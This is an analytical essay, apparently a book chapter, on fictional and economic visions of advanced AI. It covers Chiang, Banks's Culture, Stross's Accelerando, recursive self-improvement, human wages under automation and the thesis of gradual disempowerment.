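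A checked proof may also explain very little. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to work through well over a thousand cases. In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a version that a proof assistant had fully verified. This removed any reasonable doubt about the theorem, but it didn't give a simple reason why four colours suffice. The mathematician William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the controversy over the original proof arose because people wanted to understand it, and had little to do with doubts about its correctness.

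Mathematicians can therefore be sure that a checked result is right before they understand it, whereas Chiang's scientists have to decipher a paper before they can test it. The model also learned mathematics from human writing and produces manuscripts in roughly the same language, so a specialist can start reading at once and may be able to ask a model to explain a difficult step. But mathematicians may be worse off than Chiang's scientists in having so many manuscripts to read. If each took a specialist two weeks, one person would need nearly 28 years to read them all. Several hundred specialists could do it in a month or so, if they did no other work and no more manuscripts arrived.

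For now, attention is scarce, and human mathematicians' work is shifting towards choosing which results deserve it, which is interpretation much as Chiang described it. They can still prove theorems themselves, but may find this less rewarding if a machine could have done it overnight. Chess players kept playing after machines could beat them, but they play for the game itself, while many mathematicians want to be the first to discover something.

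### Chiang against the intelligence explosion

Chiang does not believe that machines will turn themselves into metahumans. He argued the case in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", an essay for The New Yorker in March 2021, in roughly these steps:

1. Good's intelligence explosion requires a mind to make itself more intelligent. No person has ever done this by thinking hard, and there is no reason to suppose that someone much cleverer would know how.
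2. Programs can already improve themselves in a limited sense. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for the machine, and it can translate its own code. If it is good at producing fast programs, it produces a faster copy of itself. When that copy repeats the process, the result is the same copy again, and any further improvement requires someone to write better code.
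3. Engineers can optimise a program heavily if they know exactly what it has to do. A generally intelligent program has to deal with tasks that nobody can specify in advance, so it is hard to know what to optimise.
4. Innovation doesn't happen in isolation, because scientists build on one another's work. Recursive self-improvement is real, but it is whole civilisations that improve themselves, through inventions such as writing and better ways of doing arithmetic.

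The compiler is a good example of self-improvement that stops after one round, but it is a poor model of AI research, where each round changes the code, the data and the training method instead of translating the same code again. The first step has a similar weakness, because people can't open up their own brains and try out changes, while researchers do that with AI models every day.

The last step is the most convincing, and Chiang had made it in "Understand" thirty years earlier, where Greco complains that the intelligence of the people around him limits his own development. However, it applies only to a machine that works alone. *Until Its Time Comes*, a reply on a science fiction blog, agrees with most of the essay but points out that nobody builds AI that way. AI systems draw on data from all over the world, and researchers work with them to find improvements. If civilisation is what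 improves itself, and AI systems do a growing share of its research, they could speed up the process without any one of them redesigning itself alone.

By 2026 there was some evidence of this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its systems in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September Anthropic added that Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and it used its own models to judge whether Claude was leading. It also sells Claude to programmers, so it benefits if people believe the figures.

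Even if they are accurate, they measure how much of the work Claude does, not how much faster the research goes. Suppose that writing code takes up 40 per cent of a research project and AI reduces that to nothing. The other 60 per cent takes as long as before, so the project goes about 1.7 times as fast. The researchers still have to choose what to try, wait for computers to run the experiments and decide what the results mean. As AI takes over one task, the remaining tasks take up a larger share of the project's time.

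The loop sustains itself only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce another at least as large, without the company adding people or chips. If each gain is half the size of the last, as in Chalmers's example, AI keeps improving AI but there is no explosion. Cunningham and co-authors concluded in September 2026 that the industry's feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves.

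Their finding is compatible with Anthropic's figures, since a loop can exist and be growing but still be too weak to run without outside help. It also gives Chiang only limited support, because he argued that an intelligence explosion was implausible in principle. The finding measures the loop's strength in 2026, which could change as soon as AI systems get better at the parts of research that people still do.

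## Iain M. Banks's Culture: people living under benevolent machines

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined machines that look after everyone. They are at least as far above the human level as Ted Chiang's metahumans, who ignore ordinary people, and Stanisław Lem's Golem XIV, which stops speaking to them. Banks's machines run the Culture, an interstellar society that he described in ten books between 1987 and 2012. Norman calls it Banks's "personal utopia" in *The Culture of ‘The Culture’*, a doctoral thesis on the series. Its people are healthy, long-lived and free to do almost anything they like, though nobody needs them to do any of it.

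### How the Culture works

Banks (1994) explained how the Culture is organised in *A Few Notes on the Culture*, an essay that his friend and fellow science fiction writer Ken MacLeod posted to an internet newsgroup for him. About thirty trillion people live in the Culture, most of them in artificial habitats. The most common habitat is an Orbital, a ring some three million kilometres across that spins to produce gravity. Its centre usually houses a Mind, an AI far more capable than any person, which runs the transport, factories and communications. Every starship also has a Mind, which acts as its brain. The ship doesn't need the people on board, whose status Banks describes as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

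The Culture has no money, because automated factories make whatever people want. Banks says this does not exploit the machines, because a computer too simple to be conscious can run a factory. He compares such a computer to an insect pollinating a fruit tree. Any work people do is much like a hobby. They live for three and a half to four centuries, can switch off pain, and have glands that release drugs into the blood on command.

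The Culture has manners instead of laws. Someone who behaves badly stops getting invited to parties. A murderer is offered treatment and assigned a "slap-drone", a machine that follows them for life to make sure they don't kill again. Anyone can call a vote on any subject, and everyone affected, human or machine, has one vote. The Mind at the hub usually carries out the decision. Votes count for less on a ship, though Banks says even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when passengers suggest a detour to watch a supernova.

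People can leave the Culture whenever they like, but they lose access to its technology. Contact, the section that deals with other civilisations, also checks that they don't arrive somewhere poorer with too great an advantage. Ships and habitats that leave, however, keep their Minds and factories and give up little more than their membership. When ships and habitats voted on whether to fight the Idirans, a religious empire, the minority who opposed the war declared themselves neutral, and many of them never rejoined.

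### What is left to do

Jernau Gurgeh, the hero of *The Player of Games* (1988), is one of the Culture's best board game players, and he is bored. He complains to an old drone that "the individual is obsolete" and that people are safe only because they don't matter. Looking for excitement, he lets another drone help him cheat to try for a perfect win that nobody in the Culture has ever managed. The drone then blackmails him, which leads him to accept a mission from Contact.

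Gurgeh travels to the Empire of Azad, where people compete for public office, including the throne, by playing a vast, complicated game. Their careers and sometimes their lives depend on the result. He is soon more absorbed than he has been for years. He beats the emperor, and the empire collapses.

Gurgeh wanted something to depend on whether he won, and the Culture's own games, though hard enough, didn't give him that. Contact can offer it only because Azad is a vicious place that the Culture wants to bring down. A society that gives its people a purpose by sending them to rescue others depends on there being others to rescue, so if Contact ever finished its work, people like Gurgeh would lose that purpose. Even in Azad he is useful mainly because he is human. A Mind would play better, but the empire would hardly have let a machine compete for the throne, much as the drinkers in *Player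 Piano* wouldn't accept a conveyor belt as a bartender.

In *Look to Windward* (2000), the alien composer Mahrai Ziller lives in exile on an Orbital. He asks its Mind whether it could write a piece that nobody could tell from his own. It says it could, so he asks why he should bother to write anything. The Mind replies that he gets the feeling of achievement, and that listeners will know someone like them wrote the music. When Ziller tells it to suppose the listeners don't know, it says that someone is then hiding information from them and the comparison isn't fair.

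Then it tells him to think like a mountain climber. Climbers may struggle for days in pain and cold, then find a party at the summit who flew there for a picnic. The climbers could have flown too if they had just wanted the view, but they wanted the struggle. The philosopher Bernard Suits had made the same point in *The Grasshopper* (1978), where he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Someone who takes the aircraft hasn't climbed the mountain at all, so the existence of aircraft can't make climbing pointless.

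This answer works better for climbers than for composers. The party at the summit may spoil some of the mood, but it takes nothing else from the climb. Ziller also wants an audience, and a Mind could fill every concert hall on the Orbital with music as good as his. He depends on the Mind's good manners and on listeners who prefer a composer to a machine. In the novel, they prefer him so strongly that tickets for his new symphony run short, and people start to barter for them and come close to reinventing money.

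In *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012), Banks removes the audience as well. Vyr Cossont's civilisation, which is as advanced as the Culture, is about to "Sublime", or leave the ordinary universe for higher dimensions. Before they go, she wants to play one notoriously difficult sonata from beginning to end. Its composer wrote it for an instrument that nobody had yet invented, and she has had two extra arms added to play it. Hardly anyone enjoys the piece, and she doesn't much like it herself. She finally plays it through when almost everyone has gone, then leaves the instrument behind.

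The philosopher Joseph Heath would say that Cossont's task could never have given her life meaning. Heath (2017) argues in *Why the Culture Wins* that hobbies are always a little frivolous because they are optional, and a person could stop without it making any difference. That is true of the sonata, but not of everything optional. Nobody has to have children, yet if a father stopped visiting his daughter, it would make a great difference to her, however well the local Mind looked after her.

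Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, examines the problem more systematically and calls it "post-instrumentality", a condition in which people no longer need to make an effort to get anything done. *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) distinguishes this from a world that has merely abolished work and scarcity. A pensioner today has no job but still shops, exercises and tidies the house. In Bostrom's world, a machine would choose better presents than she would, a pill would keep her fit and a robot would tidy. According to The Independent, he also suggests that even leisure might become redundant if brain implants could supply the satisfaction without anyone having to move.

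The Culture has almost reached that point. With his drug glands, Gurgeh could presumably switch off his boredom in a moment, but he wants a life that isn't boring, and a drug can't give him that. Bostrom draws the same distinction between feeling bored and having something worth being interested in. He lists what would remain: pleasure, rich experience, activities people enjoy for their own sake, goals they set themselves, and purposes that come from traditions and other people.

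Capable machines least threaten the purposes that come from other people. If a woman asks her brother to sing at her wedding, no machine can take his place, however well it sings, because she asked for him. Ziller's listeners give him a purpose of this kind, while Cossont has only the goal she set herself. Most people in the Culture have families and friends and live in large households of several generations, so they probably have more to live for than Gurgeh thinks, although they have no power over the Minds.

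### Horza's complaint

Banks began the series with a hero who hates the Culture. Horza, the shape-changer in *Consider Phlebas* (1987), fights for the Idirans, although he isn't one of them and doesn't share their religion. "You're ruled by your machines. You're an evolutionary dead end," he tells a Culture agent.

The remark about evolution is weak, since people who live well don't obviously owe it to anyone to evolve. The remark about rule is much stronger. A dog with a kind owner gets food, walks and a warm bed, and may have some say in where the walk goes. But its life depends on the owner's kindness, and it could do nothing if that kindness failed. People in the Culture vote and a Mind carries out the result, but they couldn't force it to if it stopped, because it doesn't need them for anything. Their consent may still be sincere, but the system would run just as well without it.

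Banks gave this side of the argument some of its best evidence. In *Excession* (1996), a group of Minds secretly provoke a cruel species into a war so that the Culture will have to defeat and reform it. They don't consult the humans or most other Minds. Another ship in the novel reads people's thoughts without permission, which the Culture regards as disgusting. The other Minds shun it and give it an obscene nickname, but it keeps doing it. The only real check on a Mind is the opinion of other Minds. *A Political History of the Future* (2018), an essay on the series, observes that the most anarchically free society imaginable is also governed by AIs.

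In his essay, Banks defends the Culture partly by arguing that living in space encourages both independence and sharing. An army can surround rebels on a planet, but a ship or habitat has to be nearly self-sufficient, and a government that destroys it loses whatever it was worth. Its independence is therefore hard to prevent. The people inside have to share because they depend on one another to stay alive. Banks sums this up as "socialism within, anarchy without". The argument explains quite well why no empire could hold the Culture's ships by force, but the same facts leave the passengers at the mercy of the Mind, which controls their air supply.

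He also argues that Minds would not want to be tyrants. The Culture's AIs design their successors to want to live, to be curious and to enjoy existence, and Banks thinks such a being would find it boring to fill the universe with copies of itself. The novels suggest that he didn't believe intelligence alone makes a machine kind. In *Look to Windward*, AIs that start out with none of their makers' prejudices always Sublime at once. The Culture's Minds stay because their designers gave them some of the Culture's attachments. That makes their kindness possible, but the system then depends on every generation of designers getting it right.

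Banks's best reply is that individuals have little power anywhere. The Culture tries to give people power in inverse proportion to their desire for it, and he says that the levers of power are widely distributed "and very short". One voter among fifty million in a modern democracy can't change much either. But if enough of those voters agree, they can dismiss their government, while the Culture's thirty trillion people could not dismiss the Minds. The Culture also doesn't clearly meet the standard Banks sets elsewhere in the essay, that a good planned economy requires the "decisive participation" of the mass of citizens in choosing its goals.

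Even so, this is about as good as benevolent rule could be. The Minds have no fixed directive like the humanoids' in *With Folded Hands*. They let people take risks, refuse treatment, die and leave, and they can admit a mistake. Many people would reasonably choose the Culture over any society that has existed, though Horza objects that they would be choosing for the last time.

### Why the Culture spreads

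Banks admitted that his people would find a life of nothing but enjoyment rather empty. He wrote that they need Contact's good works to feel "vicariously useful". Heath builds a theory of the whole society on this need:

1. In the past, a culture spread if it supported good institutions. Rome's spread because it sustained an empire, and its habits and values had to suit that task.
2. Modern societies are adopting much the same institutions, a market economy and a bureaucratic state. Cultures therefore compete less on how well they make a society work and more on how attractive they are.
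3. In the Culture, machines have solved every practical problem, so attractiveness is all that remains. Heath compares such a culture to a chain letter, which survives because people pass it on.
4. When everything is a matter of choice, people have no firm basis for choosing, and many come to treat freedom itself as the one thing that matters. They then want to bring it to others.
5. Contact satisfies that wish by steering other civilisations towards the Culture's values. It gives the Culture's people a purpose, and it also makes more societies like theirs.

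Heath concludes that the Culture exists only to reproduce itself, like the Borg, the *Star Trek* collective that absorbs every species it meets. Banks, however, makes readers like the Culture. On this reading, the war with the Idirans was so terrible, with more than 851 billion casualties, because either side's victory would have destroyed the other's reason for living.

The first part of Heath's account is persuasive because it explains why a comfortable society would go on fighting when it had so little territory to defend. But the conclusion goes too far. A habit can spread because it is contagious and still be worth having, as washing with soap is. Banks also says that Contact tries not to turn other societies into miniature versions of the Culture. Heath could answer that missionaries always say something like this, and one character in *Use of Weapons* (1990) does accuse the Culture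 of wanting everyone to be like it. A greater difficulty for Heath is that Contact is a relatively small part of the Culture, and the average citizen rarely meets one of its ships. Most people are useful only vicariously, so Contact can't be the main thing that gives their lives meaning.

### Amodei's winning strategy

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also thinks the Culture wins, but for a more flattering reason. *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay on the good AI could do, ends by discussing *The Player of Games*. *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right* (2024), a forum post about the essay, quotes the passage. Amodei calls the Culture's values "a winning strategy" because they are the sum of a million small decisions that have clear moral force and tend to bring everyone on to the same side. In the novel, Gurgeh beats the emperor at a game invented by a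 ruthless society, and Amodei takes this to show that fairness and cooperation can win even in a contest such a society designed.

They may well do so, but the novel is poor evidence for it, because Banks decided who would win. He also revealed at the end that the drone which blackmailed Gurgeh worked for Contact's secret service, Special Circumstances, and had travelled with him to the empire in disguise. The Minds had chosen Gurgeh as a weapon and hadn't told him what his victory was for. Azad loses to a much stronger power that lies to its own agent. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, argue that Special Circumstances is what attracts technology executives to the series, because it does wrong now for the sake of a good future. They don't show that Amodei reads it this way, and his passage praises the Culture's everyday decency.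 But Amodei leaves out the manipulation, which was Banks's main reservation about his own utopia.

Amodei's essay is closer to Banks on the question of purpose. He thinks, as the Mind Ziller talks to would, that it is a mistake to believe a task is meaningless because an AI could do it better, since most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind.

### Musk and the owners of the machines

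In 2018, Elon Musk called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks", as Carroll recalls in *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks*. His company SpaceX lands rockets on floating platforms named after Culture ships. Fortune (2025) reported in December that he had named the series as his best "imagining" of a world in which AI and robots had made money unnecessary.

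In a July 2026 interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, Elon Musk said that "money won't matter in 2036" because robots and AI will provide more than anyone could consume (*The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, 2026). The Economist's *Elon Musk's vision of the future* adds that he expects work to become "optional". He compared it to growing vegetables, which people still do although they can buy them. The example is better than his critics allowed, because a friend who serves home-grown tomatoes gives her guests something that a machine can't, for the same reason that a machine can't replace the brother at the wedding.

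For the years before money disappears, Musk proposes a "universal high income", paid in government cheques. Beddoes objected that this would cause inflation. But if robots doubled the output of everything while people went on spending money at the same rate, prices would halve, and the government could then double the amount of money to bring them back to where they started. If output grew as fast as Musk expects, he would be right about most prices, but not about the prices of things robots can't multiply, such as a house on a particular beach or a seat at Ziller's concert. The cheques would also be worth something only if the robots' owners were willing to sell the robots' products for them.

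Bellofiore and Vertova (2026), in *The billionaire who did away with money*, focus on that last condition. They accuse Musk of confusing the ability to produce things with the right to have them, and point out that people still starve even though the world already grows enough food for everyone. Musk told Beddoes that he might keep a quarter of his wealth after taxes, and that it would give him only control over his companies' direction. They compare him to a king who says the crown gives him almost nothing except the ability to reign.

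Beddoes also told Musk that Banks was a socialist. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview* reports that Musk denied it, while Bellofiore and Vertova say that he avoided the point. Beddoes was right, since Banks states in his 1994 essay his conviction that a planned economy can be more productive than a market and morally better. Banks also disliked the free-market version of liberty, and *The Endless Lives of Iain M. Banks* (2013) quotes him telling Wired in 2012 that "the right wing cover of libertarianism" got his hackles up.

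They disagree most about who owns the machines. In the Culture nobody owns a Mind, because a Mind is a citizen with a vote, and nobody can charge for what the factories make. Musk runs Tesla, which is building the humanoid robots he expects to do the physical work. He also holds more than 80 per cent of the votes in SpaceX, which owns his AI company. When Beddoes asked whether he would sell the robots or keep them and sell what they made, he said it would be vanity to think he could control an AI vastly cleverer than himself. He thought people should instead make sure it has good values and cares about humanity.

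If Musk is right that nobody will control such a machine, his shares will eventually matter no more than his money. Until then they matter a great deal, because the companies' owners decide which values the machines get. In Banks's fiction, a society that had already abolished private wealth made that choice, but Musk would leave it to shareholders. He did not seem troubled by Horza's complaint. When Beddoes reminded him that he had once feared people would at best become AI's pet Labradors, he answered that Labradors are "pretty happy creatures".

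Musk says he keeps control of SpaceX so that it will found a colony on Mars, even at the expense of short-term profits. In Banks's essay, the ships and habitats that formed the Culture had broken away from nation-states and commercial companies, which couldn't besiege people in space. If Banks was right, the colonists on Mars would eventually stop taking orders from SpaceX.

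## Accelerando: an economy that people cannot take part in

The Minds of Banks's Culture could do without people but look after them anyway. *Accelerando* (Stross, 2005) also imagines machines far above the human level, but these compete with one another, and people get in their way. The novel's nine linked stories, first published in a magazine between 2001 and 2004, follow three generations of one family through the twenty-first century, while an economy that human companies started dismantles most of the inner solar system.

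### From Amsterdam to Saturn

Manfred Macx, the first of the three, has almost no use for money. He patents his inventions, signs the patents over to a foundation that lets anyone use them, and gives his ideas to people who will make fortunes from them. He lives on favours from people he has helped. A consumer group pays for his hotel suite in Amsterdam, a Scottish band pays for his transport pass, and six airlines let him fly as if he worked for them. The American tax authorities keep investigating him because they don't believe anyone could live like this honestly.

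Manfred's gift economy depends on an ordinary one. His friends still pay the hotel in money, and they do it because he is one of the most inventive people alive. Stross gives no sign that a less gifted man could live the same way.

Companies are turning into programs. The firms created by Microsoft's break-up have automated their legal work. They create subsidiaries, float them on the stock market and swap ownership so fast that the company named in a tax demand no longer exists when the demand arrives, though the same staff still work in the same Mumbai offices. In San Diego, researchers are uploading lobsters one neuron at a time. The uploaded lobsters phone Manfred to ask for help getting away from humans, and he finds them work running an automated factory in space.

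Manfred's daughter, Amber, escapes from her mother, Pamela, and becomes queen of a small moon of Jupiter. She sends uploaded copies of herself and her friends to an alien device about three light years away, in a starship the size of a tin of beans. The copies come home 28 years later and find that the Amber who stayed behind has married, had a son, gone bankrupt and died. The law makes a copy liable for the original's debts, to stop people from escaping their creditors by dying temporarily. The son, Sirhan, is suing for nearly twenty years of maintenance with compound interest, and the returned Amber can't afford a body.

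By the 2070s machines are dismantling Mercury, Venus, Mars and the Moon to make computronium, matter that does as much computing as its atoms allow. The computronium will form shells around the sun that run on sunlight, a structure called a Matrioshka brain. Earth survives for now, "like a picturesque historic building stranded in an industrial park". People who want to remain human move to cities that float in Saturn's atmosphere, and they call the minds nearer the sun the Vile Offspring. Amber stands for election on a plan to flee before the Offspring dismantle Saturn too. She loses, but the lobsters, who have fared better than the humans, offer her supporters a passage out of the solar system.

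### How Economics 2.0 works

Amber's kingdom fails because the new minds invent Economics 2.0, a way of allocating resources that works better than a market. Markets find good arrangements largely by trial and error. Founders start companies, most of the companies fail, and investors move their money to the survivors. This is wasteful, and it can get stuck on an arrangement that no small change would improve, even if a very different one would be better. Organisations that adopt Economics 2.0 skip the trial and error and "trade optimally with each other". Each new member makes the system more useful to the rest, so participants leave the old market.

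Money disappears too, because a price carries very little information. If a woman offers $300,000 for a house, the seller can't tell whether she loves the garden or plans to pave it over. Economics 2.0 replaces money with detailed models of what each party wants and how much it would value each experience, and uses these to work out exchanges. The family's robot cat, Aineko, secretly an extremely intelligent AI, thinks nobody should trust such deals. Its distrust is reasonable, since a trader that can rewrite its own desires can presumably fake them.

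People can take part only if they alter their minds so drastically that they give up human consciousness. Stross doesn't fully explain why, but the rest of the system suggests a reason. A trader must have desires that others can read exactly, exist as many copies at once, and accept any alteration that makes it trade better. People have mixed feelings, keep them partly private, and want to remain one person. Someone who gave up these traits could trade, but it is doubtful that the original person would still exist to benefit.

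The Slug, an alien that Amber's crew bring home, manages well in Economics 2.0 without any surgery. It is a financial fraud that has become conscious, probably a pyramid scheme, and it has disguised itself as an animal to hide from its creditors. When bailiffs arrive to repossess Amber, her family releases the Slug into Economics 2.0, which keeps the bailiffs busy.

Marszalski observes in *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models* that every school of economics, from the mercantilists to the neoliberals, has assumed that an economy exists to satisfy human needs. Economics 2.0 instead satisfies the needs of its traders, and humans are not among them. Amber's kingdom used to pay for imported brainpower with energy from its moon's orbit. It becomes poor, without being attacked, when the new traders lose interest in what it sells.

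The poor in *Accelerando* don't starve. Amber's penniless crew receive bodies, food, clothes and houses when they reach Saturn, where floating cities grow from seeds. But they lack computing power, and so have no influence over minds that regard a planet as raw material. In a 2013 blog post, Stross compared the humans in the novel to the dodo.

### What an hour of human work is worth

An economist might ask why the Vile Offspring don't hire people. Under the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817, a less productive party can still gain from trade by selling what it gives up least to produce. Suppose a lawyer earns $200 an hour and types twice as fast as her assistant. Each hour he types saves her half an hour, in which she can earn $100. She gains by hiring him for less than $100 an hour, even though she is better at both jobs.

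The lawyer needs him because her day has a limited number of hours. An AI system can run as many copies as there are chips to run them. Suppose a copy costs $0.10 an hour and does in that hour what a person does in ten. An hour of a person's work is then worth at most one cent to an employer, whatever food costs, and someone who worked 2,000 hours a year would earn no more than $20. Comparative advantage still holds, since a person who charged half a cent an hour would find customers, but that person would have to work 400 hours to buy a $2 loaf of bread.

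If computing power is scarce, the same machine leaves people much better off. Suppose the copy could spend its hour designing drugs worth $500, and every other chip in the world has equally valuable work to do. The electricity still costs ten cents, but anyone who uses the copy for office work gives up $500. Having it do ten human hours of office work therefore costs about $500, so a person can charge up to $50 an hour for the same work. However, when a chip costs ten cents an hour to run and earns $500, people have a strong reason to build more chips. The high wage lasts only as long as valuable new uses for chips appear as fast as new chips are built.

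Ricardo's principle also leaves out the cost of arranging a trade. Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* discusses a common comparison in which AI stands to people as people stand to ants. A superintelligence would always have something better to do than small jobs, so it might pay the ants to do them. But the researcher Katja Grace pointed out in 2023 that people don't trade with ants, even though ants could do useful work in places people can't reach, because nobody can explain the job to them. People can talk, but for a mind as fast as Vinge's imagined prisoner, each second of the conversation would last more than eleven days. If explaining a job costs more than doing it, the mind won't hire a person at any wage. This is probably the best economic case for the way Economics 2.0 shuts people out.

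### Restrepo's economy

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out the effects of scarce computing power on a whole economy. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, helped develop the argument about new tasks that economists use to answer stories like *Player Piano*. He also sits on an advisory council of Anthropic, as he discloses. Here he assumes that AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. Nobody then pays a worker more than it would cost to do the job by machine:

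wage ≤ value of one unit of computing × units needed to do the worker's job

In the example above, machines can do an hour of human work in a tenth of a machine-hour. The ceiling is therefore one cent when a machine-hour is worth ten cents, and $50 when it is worth $500.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work, such as producing energy or food, must expand for the economy to keep growing, while *supplementary* work, such as hospitality or the arts, need not. He expects AI to take on every kind of bottleneck work eventually, though people may do some of it too. Comparative advantage would not reserve some essential jobs for people while AI specialised in the others. If only people produced energy, for example, its supply would stay fixed while everything else grew, and the shortage would get worse until using computers to produce it became profitable. Restrepo notes that Ricardo's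 own example of two countries requires only one of them to specialise. If the other is large enough, as AI would be in this comparison, it makes both goods and sets their relative prices.

Supplementary work may stay with people for good. Fortune (2026) reported this as an argument that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. Restrepo is more cautious and calls it an "intriguing possibility". Such jobs would pay poorly, though, because employers leave them to people when so many want them that wages are too low to justify using a machine.

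Labour's share of income falls towards zero even if nobody's pay falls. Suppose one unit of computing power can do the work of all human workers. If the world has one unit, the computers produce as much as the workers, who receive half of all income. If it has nine units, workers receive a tenth, and if it has 999, they receive a thousandth. Their total pay is the same in all three cases, but the economy is 500 times as large in the last case as in the first, and all the growth has gone to the owners of the computers.

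Restrepo nevertheless concludes that average wages would be higher than they were before AI, for this reason:

1. Suppose that a small, representative group of workers leaves the AI economy and goes back to producing things in the old way.
2. If a small economy is as productive per head as a large one, they earn what workers earned before AI.
3. In a competitive market nobody can raise total output by moving workers around, so these workers can't be producing more in their enclave than they did in the AI economy.
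4. Wages in the AI economy match what workers produce there. On average, then, they are at least as high as the old ones.

The second step is doubtful, because a small enclave could hardly make its own medicines and tractors. Restrepo himself points out that the reasoning fails if the enclave needs land or another scarce resource, because it would have to outbid the AI economy for it. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a published reply to the paper, mainly objects that the proof compares full automation with an economy that has no computing power, whereas today's workers already use a great deal of it. Thompson and colleagues add that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job. They also doubt that workers would still receive the full value of what they produce if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

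However, they expect the change to take a long time. They report that for many tasks computer vision can already do, people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Chip performance is also improving more slowly. The yearly gain for ordinary processors fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018, although the specialised chips that run AI have kept improving for longer.

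Restrepo's model doesn't produce a singularity either. If computing power grows by 20 per cent a year, so does output. If AI also does the scientific research, and each doubling of knowledge makes further progress twice as hard, output grows by 40 per cent a year, which is very fast but steady. But Restrepo assumes that computing power grows by itself. In Good's argument, machines design better machines, so the growth of computing power would depend on how much AI there already was. The model leaves out this feedback, so it can't rule out an explosion. Thompson and colleagues urge economists to include the production of computing power in such models.

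### Could wages fall below subsistence?

A worker paid one cent an hour would starve at today's prices, but prices would fall too. Suppose that the only cost of making a $2 loaf is six minutes of work at $20 an hour. If work costs one cent an hour, the loaf costs a tenth of a cent, and a worker still earns it in six minutes. Much of Restrepo's optimism depends on this point, since he measures wages by what they buy.

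Bread also takes land, though, and that land may also be needed to power machines. Suppose that an acre can either feed one person for a year or hold solar panels that power AI systems doing the work of 200 people. Leaving aside the cost of the panels and chips, a landowner can charge a rent equal to the value of 200 people's work. A person with only labour to sell could then rent a two-hundredth of an acre, which isn't enough to live on, even though AI has made everything else cheap.

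In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith argued that limited computing power would leave plenty of well-paid work for people. He acknowledged that AI might compete with people for energy, and suggested that governments could reserve some of it for human use. Matthew Barnett replied to this kind of argument in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). He pointed out that although comparative advantage guarantees that people can gain from trade, they may still not earn enough to eat.

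The usual example is the horse. The United States had more than 20 million horses in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses were as strong as before and still had a comparative advantage in something, but on most farms their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

Barnett is right about the principle, and the disagreement is about land and energy. Restrepo's figures suggest that computing power is scarce for now. He cites a 2023 estimate that the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations a second. He puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all the computers came to between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. Such comparisons are very rough, and companies have added a great many chips since then. The same source allows for 10⁵⁴ operations a second in the distant future, when machines would be competing for much more than farmland, as in *Accelerando*, where the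 inner planets are already gone.

Unlike horses, people can own land. Restrepo notes that even if wages fell, wages and rents together would still rise, so a population that owned its land would be better off. He suggests that governments could pay everyone an income from the gains, or treat computing power as a public resource and share the income from it. People without land would need such a policy, and it would depend on their having some say in it.

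### Institutions that stop needing people

In the novel, Pamela remembers a time when "corporations were just things that did as we told them". Companies were never that obedient, but they did need workers and customers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper of January 2025, Jan Kulveit and five co-authors ask what would happen if companies and governments no longer needed people. They argue roughly as follows:

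1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well, partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought.
2. Where AI is cheaper or better, organisations replace people with it. Those that refuse lose ground to those that don't.
3. As they do this, the second reason for serving people weakens, and then the first one weakens as well.
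4. Each institution affects the others. Companies can use their wealth to influence laws, and governments and companies can both shape what people read and believe.
5. People may therefore lose their influence for good, without any machine rebelling and without anyone having intended it.

A haulage firm could automate its lorries, then its offices, and end up carrying mostly chips and building materials for other automated firms. It would have no drivers to go on strike, and a consumer boycott would barely affect it because it would sell little to consumers. The government would collect more tax from the firm than from its former drivers, and might start to listen to the firm more closely than to them.

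The firm still has shareholders, though, and as long as they are people, it is working for somebody. The paper's argument is therefore weakest where many people still own shares. In *Accelerando*, companies trade ownership among themselves until it is hard to find a human owner. Laws can make that difficult. Britain and the American state of Delaware, for example, still require companies to have at least one human director, although a director who signs whatever the software recommends would satisfy the rule.

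Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected in a public comment on the paper. He doubted that people would lose control in this way if developers could make each AI system do what its user intended, at little extra cost. People would then have loyal assistants, at least as clever as the ones working for companies, that could warn them and act for them. He worried more that a few people might use obedient AI to seize power from the rest.

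His objection is strong against the idea that people would drift into powerlessness without noticing, but weaker against the idea that they would be outcompeted. Amber knows that Economics 2.0 is ruining her. A better adviser could have told her sooner, but she would still have had nothing that the new traders wanted. A warning helps people only while they still have votes, property or work to act on it with. They have all three now, so both sides have reason to settle who will own the machines before wages fall. Stross has no faith in leaving that to the market. In a passage that Robin Hanson quotes in *Stross on Singularity*, he predicts that libertarian economics, if put into practice, would end in failure or in "post-industrial feudalism".

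### Stross against the singularity

In *Three arguments against the singularity* (2011), Stross summarises his view as "Santa Claus doesn't exist", though he admits that he can't prove there won't be a singularity. He finds it "mildly distressing" that readers of *Accelerando* often assume he expects one and looks forward to it. His arguments concern human-level AI, uploading and the idea that people already live in a simulation. *What's the Likelihood of the Singularity?* (2011) lists and discusses them. Stross has since criticised technology founders who treat science fiction as a set of plans.

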